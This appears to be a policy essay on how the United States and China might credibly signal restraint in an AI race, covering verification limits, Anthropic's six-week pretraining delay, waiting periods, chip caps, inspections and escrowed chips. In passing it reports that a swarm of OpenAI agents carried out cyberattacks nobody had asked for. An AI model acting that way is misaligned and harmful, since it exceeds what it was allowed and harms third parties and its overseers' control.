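Verification is difficult for reasons that also apply to older technologies. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 technologies that modern states have used to arm themselves and asks why some were easier to control by agreement than others. It focuses on two properties. One is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might learn.

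| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to inspection | Warships and aircraft: inspectors need only limited access |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Nuclear technology: inspections must be intrusive, but states can tolerate them | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

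Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone," where inspectors who saw enough to detect cheating would also see too much else. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to limit anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War partly for this reason. Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone decides whether states reach agreements. Governments that feared a war enough might accept inspections they would otherwise refuse.

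Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), a RAND collection. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks. They reject proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognizable, for example by giving it digital watermarks or separate hardware. This could help a rival identify AI-guided weapons, but it would do less to relieve fear of a decisive lead, because the most worrying system might be a general-purpose one that a company sells for office work.

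Another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, is more hopeful about inspecting the most advanced systems. Brundage thinks a monitoring scheme could account for most of a country's computing power and reduce the unexplained remainder to an acceptable level. But he doubts that outward signs alone would show whether the computing power served civilian or military purposes. This is a serious problem for signaling through posture, because a photograph of a data center shows little about the AI inside, unlike a photograph of a tank division, which gives a fair idea of what the division could do.

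### When weaker signals might be enough

Signals must meet such a high standard in the game partly because the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive lead. Patell and Guest think real rivals would doubt at least three things: whether such a lead is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether the United States would exploit it. With the same costs as before, the rival attacks only if the combined chance is above 10 percent. If it puts the three chances at 50, 50 and 60 percent, the combined chance is 15 percent, so it attacks. A signal that halved the chance of exploitation to 30 percent would lower the combined chance to 7.5 percent, and the rival would wait. If the rival were certain of the lead, the signal would have to lower the chance of exploitation from 60 percent to 10.

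A penalty could achieve this without restraining every government. Suppose an aggressive government's gain from exploiting the lead is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. A penalty of 50 would then stop half of the aggressive governments, enough to reduce 60 percent to 30.

Doubt can also be dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues in her collection with colleagues that the greatest risk is a long period in which states are unsure of one another's capabilities and intentions and may miscalculate. In the example, a rival that mistakenly estimated each of the three chances at 80 percent would calculate a 51 percent danger and attack.

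Fearon, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI would give anyone a decisive lead over a well-armed nuclear power. The United States is vastly stronger than North Korea but cannot safely invade it, because North Korea could retaliate with nuclear weapons. To escape such retaliation, a country would need either a nearly perfect defense or a first strike that destroyed every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could realistically test. If success required 1,000 steps and each was 99.9 percent reliable, the chance of all of them working would be only 37 percent. The defender could also add decoys, or move its missile submarines to inland waters such as Lake Baikal.

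If Fearon is right, a rival's nuclear weapons could serve the same purpose as a tied-hands penalty. Suppose retaliation would reduce the aggressive state's payoff by 500. Even a 10 percent chance of it would cancel the 50 that the state hoped to gain, without voters or a third party having to impose a penalty. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes instead that the winner of the race would dominate in every field and the loser could not retaliate. Fearon's view seems more plausible for a country with well-protected nuclear forces, because even a more intelligent attacker would need a great deal of hardware to work at the first attempt. It gives no reassurance to countries without nuclear weapons. Fearon also accepts that if AI made a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, the resulting arms race could be dangerous.

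A rival might still attack because it wrongly believed a decisive lead was near. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, therefore advises the leader in AI not to exaggerate the technology's military potential, though companies seeking investment have good reason to exaggerate it. Mueller expects foreign audiences to notice whatever fits their suspicions. This means racing hard could damage trust more than holding back would restore it.

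The rival's decision also depends on what it would lose by attacking. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that states would go to war over AI. Policymakers may dismiss the danger as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a state fighting a nuclear-armed opponent over seemingly harmless activity. States might take the risk, however, if the opponent's AI were clearly improving at an explosive rate.

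A state could lose less by sabotaging a rival's AI program than by going to war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence in which states answer any bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. In the simplest model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. If sabotage reduced the rival's payoff by 2 instead of 10 and was sure to work, the rival would tolerate only a 2 percent chance of exploitation, so it would be much harder to reassure. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, replies that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious point at which to strike.

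If sabotage had only an even chance of working, the limit would rise from 2 to 4 percent. This is one argument for making AI facilities harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends doing so in the United States. But a rival that can still stop an American project has less to fear from letting it continue. Hardening the facilities discourages an attack but also removes that reassurance.

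Mazarr also expects highly advanced AI to arrive in many steps and to affect some fields much sooner than others, so that no single moment would let one country dominate. A rival could then watch how the United States used each smaller advantage, and other governments would still have ways to punish it. The United States might have to show restraint only until the rival caught up. But a gradual transition can still be quick, and an aggressive government could behave well through the early steps because it expected a larger advantage later. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, but accepts that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

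*AI and Grand Strategy*, published in January 2026 by the Washington research institute CSIS, also argues for "restraint," but it means fewer military commitments abroad, not a promise about how to use a lead in AI. It argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States, which nuclear deterrence helps to protect. If Chinese leaders saw American AI the same way, they would need much less reassurance. American troop cuts would be a weaker signal, because CSIS expects AI to let the United States replace personnel with machines and shrink its forces without losing combat power. China could discount those cuts for the same reason Washington discounted Khrushchev's in 1960.

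## Which choices in an AI program would be costly enough

Troop cuts are an indirect way to calm fears about AI. A government could instead limit the AI program itself. Its rival could judge each limit much as it would judge a troop withdrawal, by what a peaceful state and an aggressive one would each lose, how long the limit would take to reverse, who would notice, and what could replace whatever the state gave up. So far, the United States and China have mostly offered each other declarations.

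### The declarations of September 2026

At the end of a Washington summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping on 25 September 2026, the White House announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name, and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). If so, China departed from that part of the agreement within a day, at no cost.

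Breaking the rest would cost little more. A government that stopped attending the dialogue would face only some bad publicity. It could also keep quiet about an incident without clearly breaching the rules, because they are vague. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents call for a warning, and in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. If the other government discovered the silence, it might stop sending its own warnings, which would be a small tied-hands cost.

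The channel may still be useful. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, notes that the United States benefited from the direct line to Moscow that followed the Cuban missile crisis. Two governments that both want to avoid an accidental war have good reason to believe each other's messages about an accident. Patell and Guest add that regular talks give a rival fresh evidence as a government's aims change, and help the government learn whether its reassurances are working. But China would learn very little from a hotline about what the United States would do with a decisive lead.

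Trump's own remarks may have been more informative. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that on 26 September he said the country "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Three days later, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors, according to *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

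These remarks do not break the agreement, since governments can exchange views and warnings without accepting any limits. They are probably better evidence of American policy than the agreement is, because if China believes them, it has reason to speed up its own AI work, which the United States would not want. Trager gives this reason in the case of threats. A Chinese analyst might still discount the remarks a little, because Trump was also speaking to American voters and companies.

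On 29 September six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding," but it is voluntary, so a company that broke it would risk its reputation and perhaps stricter "laws or regulations," which the accord mentions vaguely.

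AI companies do risk their reputations, since 73 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by KSL worried that these companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But those people would be punishing carelessness at home. The accord concerns how companies control their own systems, so even if they complied perfectly, China would still not know how the United States meant to use those systems.

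### CSET's list of costly signals

In 2023 CSET applied Quek's four kinds of cost to AI. The first two columns of the table below give its examples, and the last adds the question that matters for reassurance. For now, the last column treats a country's government and AI companies as a single developer. A peaceful developer wants prosperity and security, while an aggressive one would use a lead in AI to dominate other countries.

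| Kind of cost | CSET's examples | Would it cost an aggressive developer more? |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models | Only if somebody would punish a breach |
| Sunk | Licensing and registration rules, large testing facilities | Probably not, since both types want AI that works |
| Installment | Long-term verification, accounting for the chips in data centers | Yes, if it would expose a secret project |
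| Reducible | Models that are easier to interpret, work on standards, safer designs | Probably not, since a well-understood model is useful for any purpose |

CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. This definition covers tied hands but not sunk costs, and it suits promises to behave responsibly better than reassurance. An aggressive government might spend heavily on testing and interpretability because it needs its AI to obey, and it would have no wish to back down. CSET's case studies covered military AI, democratic values in AI policy and companies' handling of language models, where a decisive lead was a smaller concern than it is now.

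### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an unusually clear example of restraint in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first major stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous body of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

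*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about 23 percent of a six-month lead and 12 percent of a twelve-month one.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a far smaller number. Its estimates, in Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, compare the delay with a *waiting period*, during which a company may not use a new model for research into more capable ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period, and Amodei has proposed a legally required one of 60 to 90 days.

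| Measure | What it postpones | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period, kept throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period, kept throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
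| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay, and all the estimates are very uncertain. The estimates for the longer waiting period also generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model.

A six-week delay may set research back by only a few days because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff can still test ideas, improve existing models and prepare a better training run for January. They lose six weeks of help from the new model. Suppose that model would have made research 6 percent faster. Work that takes 42 days without it would have taken 42/1.06, or 39.6 days, so the delay sets research back by 2.4 days.

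A short waiting period for every new model can set research back more than a longer one-time delay, because the wait recurs and later models may speed up research much more. If a new model would double the pace of research, 14 days without it would set research back by 7 days, and four such waits would set it back by four weeks. The speeds in these examples are invented, and the AI Futures Project's own model is more elaborate.

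The right measure of the delay depends on what a rival fears. If China is worried about the date of Anthropic's next model, the delay gives up 12 to 23 percent of the American lead. If it is worried about how soon AI could give the United States a decisive advantage, the better measure is two or three days, or 0.5 to 1.6 percent of that lead.

China would also have trouble confirming the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether outsiders could tell it from "safety-washing," since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to use its computers for later stages of training. Another replied that if such a specific public claim were false, Anthropic would risk an employee exposing it. That risk is a tied-hands cost, and a fairly credible one in a company whose staff care about safety, but it is better evidence that the delay is real than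 of what the delay means.

Amodei said the delay was meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic did not present it as reassurance for China, and an aggressive developer would want both improvements. In a new form of the security dilemma, better security could even worry Chinese officials, because the measures that keep criminals from stealing a dangerous model would also protect an American lead by removing one way for China to catch up.

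The delay should therefore change a Chinese official's estimate of American aims very little. Suppose the official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the United States is peaceful, and that 50 percent of peaceful developers and 40 percent of aggressive ones would have delayed in the same circumstances. Learning of the delay raises the estimate only to 35 percent.

According to another comment on StanislavKrym's post, safety problems had forced OpenAI to slow down by about as much that autumn. Almost any developer would want to slow down after such problems, so the slowdown is weak evidence of OpenAI's aims. Anthropic said no incident caused its delay, which makes the delay somewhat better evidence of caution. But a developer can be cautious about losing control of AI and still want to dominate other countries with it.

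### Pausing to show China that America is serious

Lifland and the AI Futures Project propose a much larger step. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China," and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, going as slowly as it could without losing.

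In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He does want to slow down, for two reasons he gave in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for.

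Much of the disagreement is about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he suggested using export controls to build a lead over China and then spending part of it on safety, perhaps six months out of two years. That share, 25 percent, is near the top of the range for the November delay. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down.

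Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than any American lead. The United States does not need China's trust if Amodei is right, because it can use its lead to work on safety. If Lifland is right, the United States needs an agreement with China and has to persuade China that it would keep one.

A pause would be a much stronger signal than the six-week delay. If China kept working at full speed, three months without any American research would use up a quarter to a half of a lead of 6 to 12 months. An aggressive United States would hate to lose that much, but so would a peaceful one that feared Chinese domination as much as Amodei does. The pause would distinguish the two only if the aggressive one would hate it considerably more. The pause would also be easy to end, as Lifland's fallback plan explicitly assumes.

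A pause might still reassure China because it would narrow the gap. Like Fuerst's rising states, the United States would be limiting what it could do, whatever its intentions. A pause could also show that American leaders feared losing control of AI, which would give them a selfish reason to agree on limits and keep to them. This may be what Lifland means by seriousness, which is a weaker claim than good will and probably easier to prove. The main objection is that China could prolong the talks while it caught up, although the prospect of the United States returning to full speed would give it some reason to settle.

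### Limiting research and refusing military work

A waiting period restricts the use of AI to build better AI, the activity that should worry a rival most. The company can presumably still sell the new model during the wait, so a developer that mainly wants customers gives up less under this rule than one that is counting on rapid self-improvement. But the company could abandon the rule in a day, and only insiders would know.

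A cap on research computing goes further. Suppose a developer that splits its chips evenly between research and serving customers agrees to use no more than a quarter of them for research. It can sell the computing power this frees up. A developer that wants revenue gives up some future products but earns more now, while one that wants a decisive lead loses half the research computing it would use to get one.

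Lifland prefers caps on research chips to a rule that blocks models whose safety lags behind their abilities, and expects decisions about blocking models to involve contested judgments. A cap would also suit a rival better, because a number of chips is easier to check than a judgment about safety. But a developer could move chips back to research within hours, and the data center would look the same from outside. Better algorithms could also let a developer do more with the research chips it was still allowed to use.

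Refusing military work is a weak signal of peaceful intent when only one company does it. In 2025 the Pentagon gave AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A company that turned down such a contract would give up a small sum by the industry's standards, and the armed forces could go to one of the others. If every company refused, or the government renounced military AI altogether, a peaceful state would also lose a lot, because it could not use AI to defend itself. Even then, general research could produce new weapons.

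Patell and Guest suggest a narrower version, in which developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. This would still allow ordinary defense work and require a peaceful developer to give up almost nothing. It might be a modest signal even if an American government could easily get around it, and a better one if changing the documents required a slow, public process.

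### Letting others look, and counting chips

The best evidence that a developer is keeping to a limit would come from people inside the company. Anthropic has begun to admit outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei calls this the key step in making promises to slow down verifiable, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Evaluators could confirm that a training run had not started, or that nobody had used a new model for research before the waiting period ended. This would reassure Chinese officials only if they trusted the evaluators, which is more likely if China had some say in choosing them.

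Inspections make even a peaceful developer reveal some commercial and military secrets, which is a serious problem because AI is used in so many unrelated activities. An aggressive developer also loses the chance to build a lead unnoticed. It could expel the inspectors in a day, as North Korea did in 2009, but everyone would see it happen. If a decisive lead was still months away, its rivals would have time to respond.

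Inspectors can report only on the places they visit, and chip accounting is meant to cover the rest. If inspectors find 950,000 of a country's million advanced chips at declared sites, whether a rival should worry about the other 50,000 depends on how many a dangerous project would need, and that number falls as algorithms improve. CSET classed chip accounting as an installment cost because a developer has to keep submitting to it. Patell and Guest also discuss hardware that would enforce limits on what chips can do, but its designers expect it might take several more years to develop.

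Some proposals go much further. On Lawfare, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discussed *AI 2040*, a plan he wrote with colleagues in which the United States and China become extremely open about their AI research so that neither feels forced to race. For the nearer term, IFP, a Washington research institute, suggests using the new dialogue with China to prepare methods of verification. That would give the talks a purpose beyond exchanging views, though a government gives up far less by agreeing to study inspections than by admitting inspectors.

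### Chips as hostages

In the Peloponnesian War, each side held people the other wanted back. Chips could serve as hostages too. Suppose the United States kept a third of its AI chips in a neutral country that promised to seize them if the United States used AI to attack China. American companies could use the chips in the meantime, so a peaceful United States would lose little unless the host seized them without cause, while an aggressive one would lose them by attacking.

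Assets held in escrow are a reducible cost, but escrowed chips that stay in use are closer to a tied-hands cost. A peaceful owner therefore loses less by putting up chips than by depositing money or treasure, which would sit idle.

But chips lose value as better ones appear. In the earlier example, a deposit had to be worth at least 50 to restrain an aggressive state. If the chips were worth 60 at first and lost half their value every two years, they would fall below 50 after a little more than six months. The United States would have to keep adding new chips to the deposit, and China would have to keep checking that it did.

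Seizing chips also wouldn't take back what they had already produced. The United States could copy a model's weights home before attacking and run the model on the two-thirds of its chips it still held. Losing the other third would reduce how much work its AI could do, but perhaps not enough to matter if it already had a decisive lead. The hostage is therefore most useful early, when the United States would still need the chips to get ahead.

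Choosing a host is just as difficult. China would trust itself to hold the chips, but it would be tempted to keep them for its own AI. Placing them there would also defeat the purpose of American export controls, which Amodei wants to maintain. A neutral country would have to defy the United States just when the United States was strongest. Both problems would be smaller if each rival placed a similar number of chips where the other could shut them down but not use them, which would require locks that neither side could break.

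### Exposed data centers and released weights

A developer that leaves its data center open to sabotage gives its rivals a kind of hostage, since they could interrupt its work if they became frightened enough. This should bother an aggressive developer more, because it has more reason to expect an attack. Building underground or scattering computers across many sites takes months or years, and much of the construction is visible to satellites, so a rival would have warning if the developer decided to protect itself. But a peaceful developer that leaves its data center exposed also gives up protection from terrorists and from an opponent that attacks by mistake. Frelinger and Mueller recommend hardening American facilities for such reasons, so a hardened data center is poor evidence of hostile aims.

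Hiding a data center is more suspicious, though secrecy can also have innocent purposes, such as preventing theft. If a country had agreed to declare all its large sites, the discovery of a secret one would be strong evidence against it, much as a hidden field hospital would be evidence that an army was preparing to invade. Without such an agreement, the country could say it was only protecting its property.

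Releasing a model's weights is the only one of these choices that a developer cannot reverse, because it cannot get the weights back once others have copied them. Release also lets anyone test what the model does. If the model is the best in the world, releasing it gives away whatever lead depended on secrecy. A developer that planned to use that lead aggressively could no longer do so, while a peaceful one would still lose a great deal of revenue. Terrorists and criminals could also use the model, and a peaceful government might refuse to release it for that reason alone.

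A developer can release an older model and give up little of its advantage. If the United States is 6 to 12 months ahead of China, a year-old model gives Chinese companies little that they don't already have. Even a developer that released its newest model would still have more chips than those companies to run it on, and possibly a better, unannounced model.

### How the choices compare

| Choice | Cost to a peaceful developer | Cost to an aggressive developer | Time to reverse | Visibility to a rival | Ways around it |
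|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying one training run | A late product | Little more | Days | Low | Other research; other companies |
| Waiting before using a model for research | Slower research | More, if it relies on self-improvement | Immediate | Low without evaluators | Slightly older models; other companies |
| Capping research computing | Some future products | Much of its possible lead | Hours or days | Low without inspectors | Better algorithms; undeclared chips |
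| Refusing military work | Contracts and help with defense | Little if another company steps in | Days or weeks | Partial | Other companies; civilian research |
| Admitting inspectors and accounting for chips | Secrets | Secrets and the chance of surprise | A day, but publicly | High at declared sites | Secret sites |
| Keeping chips where others could seize them | Risk of wrongful seizure | The chips, if it attacks | Months | High | Chips at home; copied weights |
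| Leaving data centers exposed and in view | Protection from sabotage | The same, with more reason to expect it | Months or years | High | Hidden sites |
| Releasing the newest weights | Revenue; danger of misuse | Its lead in that model | Never | Complete | Better secret models; more chips |

In Patell and Guest's most demanding case, with the numbers used earlier, a sacrifice must cost an aggressive state more than six times what it costs a peaceful one. None of these choices clearly meets that threshold. Of those a peaceful developer could easily accept, capping research computing comes closest, but it is among the hardest to see and the easiest to undo. Inspectors and chip accounting would make the cap easier to see and give some warning if it were lifted, so combining them with a cap is worth much more than either alone.

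The combination could also work without changing China's opinion of American aims. In the earlier example of a rival unsure whether a decisive lead was possible, the combined danger was 15 percent, and the rival would go to war if the danger exceeded 10 percent. If a verified cap halved the chance of the United States gaining such a lead, the danger would fall to 7.5 percent and the rival would wait, even though it was still as suspicious of American aims as before.

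### Whether a company's restraint says anything about its government

American restraint in AI has so far come mostly from companies. CSET warned in 2023 that companies' motives may diverge from the government's, and added that messages from the two can be more credible when they match. The messages conflicted in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic slowed down and called for laws to make others do the same, while the president said there would be no brakes and called fears that AI might kill people a hoax.

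A company's delay is evidence of its government's peaceful intent only if a peaceful government is more likely than an aggressive one to permit or cause it. The US government does not appear to have caused this delay, but it did allow it. That might slightly reassure Chinese officials, since a government determined to race regardless of the consequences might have pressed Anthropic to continue. But an aggressive government could also have ignored the delay because it had other companies to rely on. If another American company was only a month behind Anthropic, a six-week delay could shorten the national lead by a month at most.

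A law would be better evidence. If Congress required all companies to observe the 60- to 90-day waiting period that Amodei proposes, no American competitor could legally fill the gap, and repealing the law would take time and attract attention. China would still need to know whether the law covered the government's own projects.

Some Chinese observers might instead treat the companies and the government as one, as the military researchers who wrote about Google DeepMind did. They would then take the companies' ambitions as seriously as their restraint. In an essay about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic writes that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China if they stop Chinese companies from evading export controls and copying American models. It adds that the lead would help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts. A reader in Beijing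 could then see the six-week delay as giving up a small part of a lead that Anthropic hopes to enlarge.

A commentary from a research center at Fudan University in Shanghai, published before the November delay, is similarly wary. It discusses an earlier Anthropic proposal for a pause that would take effect only if laboratories in several countries stopped together under effective verification. The commentary notes that both the United States and China would have to take part, and it presents the proposal as part of a broader strategy that also includes defense work, cybersecurity and political advocacy. This is one academic reading and may not reflect the Chinese government's views. Still, the suspicion is reasonable, because a company gives up little by proposing a conditional pause unless others accept. In November Anthropic gave up some time without waiting for anyone else. That partly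 answers the complaint about conditions, but an ambitious defense contractor would also want its models to be secure and obedient.
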